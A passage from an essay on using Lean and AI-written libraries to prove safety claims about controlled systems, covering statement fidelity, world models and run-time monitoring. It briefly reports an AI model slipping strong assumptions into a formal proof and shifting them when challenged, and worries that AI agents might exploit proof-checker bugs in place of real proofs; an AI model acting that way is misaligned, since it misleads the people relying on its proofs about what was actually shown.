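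Larger libraries also take more time and memory to build. Building Lean Pool from scratch on a 16-processor machine took an hour and 20 gigabytes of memory, against 37 minutes and 7 gigabytes for Mathlib. This is manageable, but some proofs need far more computation. theHigherGeometer (2026) points to a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis numerically up to a height of 10⁸. It has 240 million lines and took a supercomputer 240,000 processor-hours to build, or 27 years on one processor. A safety proof that splits a neural network's inputs into millions of regions could need an amount of computation closer to this than to that of an ordinary theorem.

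### Whether anyone can build on unpolished proofs

In February 2026, Buzzard started a Zulip discussion, *sloplib*, in which he imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AI adds whatever it can prove. He expected its proofs to be ten times longer than an expert would write and its definitions to have few supporting theorems. He had the impression that most maintainers were horrified by the idea, but he had no coherent argument against it and asked for one.

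Joseph Myers replied that the factor of ten in length would apply at every level, because an AI system would write needlessly long proofs, use too many intermediate theorems and duplicate whole theories. A result n levels deep would then be 10ⁿ times too long. The two versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof differ in length by a factor between 10² and 10³, so he was right that the waste could compound. But the short version appeared within five days, which supports Kontorovich's reply that other AI agents could clean up afterwards. Lean Pool's maintainers have accepted two library-wide clean-ups that removed 45,217 and 54,965 lines, but these made builds only 3% and 6% faster, so shorter code is not always much faster to check.

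Others doubted that AI could build on its own work. Shreyas Srinivas had asked GPT-5.2 to formalize the standard distributed-computing theorem that computers can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them might fail. The model handled the definitions well but added very strong assumptions to important steps. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Degenne observed that AI systems were proving theorems about Mathlib's well-designed objects, and asked how much of that ability would remain if the definitions were sloppy and AI-written.

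Much of the shortage remained. Seven months later, AI agents finished the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose slow progress Buzzard had complained about in the same discussion. Proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed, each built from many layers of AI-written theorems that depend on one another. All three projects started from fixed goals that experts understood, which kept the systems from proving something easier. In November, the study of scientific computing software still found Srinivas's problem in a setting where the goals were less settled.

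Evidence that outsiders reuse such work is thinner. Ilin cites an audit of solutions to LeanEval, a set of research-level formalization problems. More solutions contained code matching Lean Pool's than code matching any other repository in the comparison, which excludes ordinary imports such as Mathlib. The count includes copied code, and the matching code can also come from the original project that Lean Pool imported, not from Lean Pool itself. Ilin lists five cases of reuse, none of which concerns control or engineering. Two are his own projects. One of the others uses an archived theorem about finite graphs to prove a result about groups, and another republishes an archived theorem about the motion of three bodies under gravity.

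The disagreement about definitions is more important for safety proofs. Alex Meiburg predicted that bad definitions would ruin the library, because later AI systems would build on them and imitate them. Kontorovich relayed Christian Szegedy's opposing argument that mathematics corrects itself, because theorems that should follow from a wrong definition will fail and somebody will fix the definition.

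Szegedy's argument works less well for safety than for algebra. An algebraist who gets the definition of a group wrong soon finds that standard theorems are false. An engineer who defines failure as "the tank is above 5 degrees at minute 100" can still prove every theorem she wants, and more easily than with a correct definition, because hers ignores the first 99 minutes. AI review is an uncertain safeguard. Lean Pool used an AI service to check, among other things, whether statements matched what they claimed. When the service reviewed the same submission more than once, its verdicts matched in 37 of 69 comparisons, though the code had sometimes changed in between. Ilin's team later switched the service off.

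Martin Dvořák suggested allowing AI to add theorems only about definitions already in Mathlib, so that nobody would have to check new definitions. Jireh Loreaux replied that this wouldn't get very far. It would be enough for the simple tank, because Mathlib already defines everything in the claim except the tank's own equation and numbers. It would also be enough for the barrier theorem behind that claim, which an engineer can state using a sequence of random quantities and their conditional expectations. Loreaux's objection does hold for hybrid systems, which need new definitions.

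### Whether a safety proof needs to be elegant

Some of the strongest objections to Buzzard's imagined library don't apply to safety proofs. Massot called the prospect of AI taking over fundamental mathematics a horrifying dystopia, because people do it for the pleasure of understanding it together. He said he was not talking about software verification or other practical uses of Lean. Loreaux argued, correctly, that unreadable proofs are useless for explaining, teaching and creating mathematics, but a grid operator mainly wants to know whether the theorem holds.

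Mathematicians already accept theorems on this basis. Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 265 pages long and still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. It may be years before anyone understands the whole argument, but people can already use its conclusion. Terence Tao offered an older example from his Equational Theories Project, which settled 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Automated provers and brute-force searches settled most of them, and people learned nothing from most of the proofs. A company that has to certify thousands of similar pumps could treat its proofs the same way.

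The structure of a proof still affects how much work the next one takes. An AI system might prove the tank's bound with the coefficient 0.9 written into every step. A new heater would then break every step that uses the old number. A general proof is no harder to write and would still apply. But an AI system could also easily redo the narrow proof, so a general proof is useful here but not essential.

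AI-written code creates more extra work when people have to work with it directly. Markus de Medeiros described someone who had used AI to translate Iris, a large framework for verifying programs, into Lean. The code was about ten times as long as the original, and the later stages, which built on earlier AI-written ones, contained huge proof terms. De Medeiros planned to rewrite it instead of fixing it. A control-theory library with clear definitions and ugly proofs would probably avoid most of this trouble if its users needed to read only the statements.

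### Which applied areas AI has filled

AI has quickly formalized some areas of applied mathematics. Garg's agents have covered much of queueing theory and a good deal of probability. Lean Pool has projects on linear programming, on fast optimization methods, and on how the motion of many particles leads to the Vlasov equation, which physicists use to model plasmas. It also has Freedman's inequality, so an engineer can now import the hardest ingredient of one of the tank's tighter bounds.

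A small amount of formalized work is relevant to power grids too. Ilin's bibliography includes a Lean library by Ben Cassie for the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators synchronize. Engineers use versions of that model to study whether generators on a grid stay synchronized. But the model has no controller, and a theorem about synchronization would need further work to yield a bound on the probability of a blackout.

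None of the twelve largest projects in Lean Pool concerns control. They include a complex structure on the six-sphere, the classification of surfaces, and sphere packing, and only the project on fluid equations deals with a physical system. The control library of Doll and Shames still lacks barrier certificates for random systems. Difficulty can't explain that gap, because the missing theorem has a proof a few lines long and should be easy for systems that can formalize the Riemann hypothesis.

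AI has mostly filled areas that have a published paper or a named theorem somebody wanted formalized. Controlled random systems need a set of compatible definitions more than any one famous result, so they would not appeal to people looking for an impressive target.

### Who decides what to formalize

AI companies have put their largest efforts into famous problems, which mathematicians also reward most. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes that mathematicians earn jobs and prizes by proving hard theorems but get no official credit for good definitions. This did little harm when the person who proved a theorem had usually also invented the definitions it needed. Bessis thinks AI has broken that link, because it can prove theorems without producing ideas others can use. He was also puzzled that start-ups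 raised so much money for pure mathematics when science and technology are a much larger market.

So what gets written still depends on people's incentives, though the people have changed. It also depends on what the archives accept. Ilin worries that Mathlib grows only linearly because its human review is so strict, and Lean Pool exists partly to escape that limit. But Lean Pool accepts only serious, complete formalizations of named results. Its maintainers removed a project on the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, because it was too small. An engineer with twenty useful but minor facts about feedback loops could be turned away from both libraries.

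Tau Ceti is a better route for her. She needs to write a good roadmap, persuade its reviewers, and pay for the AI, but she doesn't need to know Lean well or find a Mathlib maintainer willing to look after her subject indefinitely. At list prices, Garg's early papers cost roughly $900 each to formalize, so a funder like ARIA could commission an entire textbook for a small fraction of its budget. According to the README, good roadmaps require deep expertise in each subject, and Tau Ceti's organizers are still learning how to write them.

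The list of control theory topics that Schäg posted on Zulip in 2023 was the start of a roadmap. Someone could now extend it to random systems, settle the main definitions with a few control theorists, and have AI agents write most of the rest. This might take one determined expert a few months, but that expert would need a reason to spend the time on definitions.

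## Whether the missing piece is the library or the model of the world

If all the missing theory were written, an engineer could prove many more safety theorems. She would still have to check that each theorem means what she thinks it means, and that its description of a tank matches the tank in her factory, because the kernel checks neither. Some critics think these checks are the hard part of a safety proof. If they are right, both the pessimists and the optimists about Mathlib have overrated libraries.

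### True theorems that say the wrong thing

Lean's users have recently put a lot of work into making proof checking trustworthy. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public collection now includes 36 checkers for Lean proofs. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a formally verified checker that people used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

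None of these checkers can detect a formal statement that expresses the wrong claim. In a 2025 Lean Zulip discussion, Violeta Hernández distinguished tricks that fool the checker from cases in which "the theorem statement being claimed isn't even the correct one". The second kind is a failure of statement fidelity, which requires a formal statement to mean what its authors and readers think it means.

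Buzzard gives a two-line example of a misstated theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He states Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it, but nobody can prove it, so the author would soon discover the mistake. Errors that make a statement weaker than its author intended are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds.

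Some published Lean code states a weaker result than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. But a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily think that a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

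The heated tank shows how small the difference can be. Here are two safety statements about its first 100 minutes:

For every t from 1 to 100, Pr(|X(t)| ≥ 5) ≤ 0.001.

Pr(|X(t)| ≥ 5 for some t from 1 to 100) ≤ 0.001.

The first statement limits the risk at each minute, and the second limits the risk over the whole run. The earlier tank starts on target and has a 0.0004 chance each minute of a 5-degree jump. A minute after a jump, the controller has brought the deviation back to a safe 4.5 degrees. The probability that the tank is unsafe at any particular minute is therefore about 0.0004, so the first statement is true. But the risk over the whole run was about 0.039, which is 39 times the limit in the second statement, so that statement is false.

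The first statement implies only that the risk over the whole run is at most 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, so a company that proved it and advertised a risk of one in a thousand would be misleading its customers, perhaps without knowing it. The power grid involves 288 decisions a day, so a limit of one in a million at each decision allows a daily risk of up to 288 in a million.

Engineers can learn to spot such differences. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game they used to teach colleagues. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one imported from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, then tried to tell which was which. They report that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. A control engineering group could play the same game with pairs like the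 two statements about the tank.

### Who can check a definition

For a famous theorem, the formal statement a person has to read is usually short. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026), who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, reports that his formal proof took about 20 work-years, while Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. The statement of Fermat's theorem still fits in two lines, and all its definitions come from Mathlib, whose reviewers have checked them.

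Other theorems need far more reading. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. He also discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions in Tau Ceti determine the theorem's meaning. Many of them define the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. This is reasonable, since the theorem would have been false if a definition had left out one of the groups.

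A safety theorem about a grid has the same problem on a larger scale, because the whole world model is part of the statement. Somebody has to check the description of every power station and line, as well as the definition of a blackout, even though nobody needs to read the proof. AI systems that write better proofs don't shorten that description. A successful proof is also weak evidence that the description is correct, since leaving out a power line can make a grid easier to certify.

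The people who can check a definition also change as the definitions become more specific:

| Definition | Who can tell whether it is right | What would expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | Any probability theorist who reads Lean | The many theorems in Mathlib that use it |
| Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | Probability theorists and control theorists | Theorems about simple systems with known answers |
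| A blackout as a frequency outside 49.5–50.5 hertz | Grid engineers and regulators | Comparison with records of past blackouts |
| How a generator responds when frequency falls | Engineers who run that type of generator | Measurements |

An engineer can rely on other people's checks of the first definition. Mathlib's reviewers can't help her with the last two, so she needs grid experts, few of whom read Lean. ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and it wants tools that help people audit them by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the tank, such a tool could show the engineer a run that reaches 5 degrees at minute 40 and is back at 4.5 degrees by minute 41. She could say whether that counts as a failure without reading any Lean, and her answer would decide between the two statements.

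Automatic checks are a poor substitute for this kind of audit. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote formal models of games and of open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed an automatic validity check, but only 28 exactly matched a reference model. The language models tended to add structure that a game didn't have and to leave out expected parts of open-ended situations. Content checklists barely detected these differences, and only a structural comparison with the reference exposed them. The choice of game predicted agreement better than the language model did, which suggests that the difficulty lies in deciding how to represent a situation.

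These were first attempts, and an exact match is a strict test because two models can look different but behave identically. So the 28 matches probably understate how many models were usable. The result still matters for safety, because a planner that works perfectly on a wrong model will compute the wrong risk.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

A statement can match its author's intent exactly and still describe the world badly. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this mismatch will defeat safety proofs for the threats that matter most. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The tool did not guarantee that the landing would succeed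 or that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

He also argues that somebody would already have proved that a drone can't crash if such proofs were practical, because one would be worth a great deal of money. The ACAS X proof is a partial precedent, because it concerns the motion of aircraft, but it applies only if pilots and aircraft behave as the model assumes.

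The modelling problem is worst when a threat involves human bodies or minds. Dickson writes that to predict exactly what a new virus would do, one would have to simulate it inside a person for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect theory, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine also can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of her.

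Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. Two years later, AI systems have proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the study of AI-written world models found that most of them didn't match their references. His claim that advocates mostly want failure rates of 0% is weaker. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write that way, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that only near-certainty is interesting for something like a machine that makes DNA, but a grid operator would be glad to have a sound bound of one in a million.

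In reply to Dickson, Omohundro supported his claim that engineering already has formal models by citing a mechanical engineering handbook. It contains differential equations for bearings, gears and springs, and tables of measured values such as the viscosity of lubricants and the loads at which ball bearings wear out. The equations and values come from a mixture of physics and experiments. The world has about five million bridges, and they fail so rarely that a collapse makes the news. He suggested that engineers write the design rules for bridges in Lean, so that anyone could check a proof that a particular design follows them.

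He added that tests alone, without any physics, can bound the risk if the conditions of use match the test conditions. Engineers also need physics because testing alone can take too long. For the tank, showing with 95% confidence that the risk in a 100-minute run is below one in a million would take about three million runs in a row without a failure, or about 570 years on a single tank.

Another participant objected that design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule while looking for gaps in them. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful AI adversary. He pointed to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until the electrical disturbance flips bits in nearby cells. The attack can work even when the chip's digital design is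 correct, because it exploits the underlying physics.

Omohundro sees Rowhammer as a reason to extend formal models to the electrical level. But *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, argues that a formal specification of the world is itself a model, and that adding detail moves its boundary without showing that nothing important lies outside. Developers can certify that the specification omits nothing important only if they first set explicit bounds on the world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a similar objection to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, that a policy can pass the verifier under a wrong model and still be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept this, since they claim a guarantee only relative to the world model. The disagreement is over how often the model will be good enough.

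A wrong assumption can matter far more than anything in the proof. The tank's bound of 10⁻⁹⁴ assumes that each minute's disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. The engineer could not learn from any library's theorems that this assumption fails if, for example, somebody leaves a door open and a single draught lasts for the whole 100 minutes. The disturbance at any one minute would still have the same normal distribution, but the tank's deviation would drift towards ten times the draught, and the probability of reaching 5 degrees would be about 6 in 10 million. If a typical draught were also 0.15 degrees instead of 0.1, the probability would be about 9 in 10,000.

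### Cautious models

In early 2025, Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, answered Dickson and other critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and probably much more. Engineers then don't need complete starting conditions, only ranges that certainly contain the true values.

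Over-approximation solves the problem of the open door. Suppose the engineer drops the probabilities and assumes only that no disturbance exceeds 0.5 degrees, whatever their pattern. By the same one-line argument, the tank then stays within its limits even if the door is open all day. She can support that assumption with the size of the door and the coldest weather on record, which are easier to establish than the independence of draughts. However, the proof fails if a draught of 0.6 degrees is possible.

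Ammann proposes a similar approach for viruses. Predicting how ill a virus will make somebody is hopeless, but scientists might show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, says in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that models of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Replying to Ammann, he called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible" and the whole programme "vaporware", and asked for a demonstration.

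His objection is much stronger for biology than for heated tanks. Ammann herself says that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems when discussing feasibility and the dangers of advanced AI when discussing importance. This is a fair criticism of the case for safety proofs as a response to AI risk in general, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a safety proof for a grid is possible.

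### Checking the model while the system runs

Developers can also keep testing a model after deployment. ARIA wants software that compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and reports any mismatch that might affect safety. It describes a design in which developers would certify a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller together.

For the tank, a monitor could calculate each disturbance by subtracting 0.9 times the previous deviation from the new one. The model expects disturbances of around 0.1 degrees in size. Suppose the open door adds 0.6 degrees a minute to a tank that starts 1 degree too warm. The deviation reaches 5 degrees after 16 minutes. But three disturbances of 0.6 in a row are practically impossible under the model, so the monitor can raise an alarm after three minutes, when the deviation is about 2.4 degrees. The backup controller then has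 13 minutes to act.

A monitor is much less useful when a system can fail suddenly than when it drifts out of its safe range. If a 5-degree jump can happen within a minute, the first sign that the model is wrong may be the failure itself. Blackouts often include both gradual drift and sudden events.

Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This objection is partly about the word "guarantee", which suggests more than a theorem about a model can deliver. But the theorem and the monitor are useful together, because the theorem shows that the tank is safe if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether the model is right.

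A backup controller also reduces how much anyone has to prove. In the arrangement Ammann describes, a complicated main controller doesn't have to be safe for all time. The verifier checks only that, over the next two steps or so, the system stays in a condition from which the simple backup can recover. The backup still needs a long-term proof, which also depends on a model, but that model can be cautious, like the 0.5-degree cap.

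Observations can also improve the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which systems learn world models with a measurable error, and proposes agents that refine a model while verifying their behaviour against it. This partly answers Dickson, since an engineer could include the measured error in her bound. But the error describes only the conditions under which it was measured. If a door has always been closed, the data don't show what happens when it opens.

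### What each position loses

How much the model matters depends on the system. Models of ordinary software are close to the real thing, while models of a virus in a human body are so poor that a better library would make no difference. Power grids are in between. Engineers have good equations for generators and lines, but weather, customers and unusual combinations of faults are harder to model, and a one-in-a-million bound depends on those combinations.

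If the model is the bottleneck, pessimists about Mathlib may be right about its culture but overestimate how much it matters. Somebody could write the barrier theorem outside Mathlib in an afternoon, but even welcoming maintainers couldn't tell an engineer whether the draughts in her factory are independent. The pessimists' concern about review becomes stronger, though, because people can review only what they understand, and a model of a generator needs a reviewer who knows generators.

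The optimists' case suffers more, because Mathlib could grow to include all of control theory and still contain nothing about any particular grid. Most of the errors would be in the description of the grid. The optimists can still argue that Mathlib's definitions are the ones an engineer least needs to check herself, so stating her claim mostly in those terms leaves her more time to check the rest.

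If the missing piece is the model of the world, the case for purpose-built languages is weakened least, because ARIA already plans for human audit and run-time monitoring, and its language is meant for domain experts. HASH's interviews with people in the pharmaceutical industry are the kind of work that improves a model. But much of ARIA's plan is about larger proofs and faster checking, which do not improve a bad model. Nobody has yet shown that experts write more accurate models in a dedicated language than with a well-designed library in Lean.

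### What a library can still do

Shared definitions can prevent many errors in how claims are stated. If a control library had one carefully reviewed definition of "the probability of ever becoming unsafe within T steps", an engineer who used it could not accidentally state the risk for each minute instead. The definition would need only a few lines, and everyone who imported it would benefit from the same review.

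A library can also store tested models. The handbook that Omohundro cited does this on paper. For each model of a pump or generator, a formal version could include the equations, the measured range of each parameter, and the measurement conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that any safety claim state the domain, threat, time horizon and version for which it was tested. AI-written models could also be compared with the tested ones, and in the study of game models that kind of comparison was the only check that worked. Compiling such a library would require access to equipment and data, so a manufacturer or grid operator would be better placed to run it than Mathlib's maintainers.

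Lean is also well suited to recording assumptions. A library could define "independent disturbances" once and require every theorem that relies on it to list it as a named assumption. An engineer who finds the door open could then search for the factory guarantees that no longer apply. She could also use the listed assumptions to decide what to monitor. If a theorem assumes that disturbances stay below 0.5 degrees, she could set an alarm at 0.5 degrees, and if it assumes that they are independent, she could test whether one minute's disturbance predicts the next.
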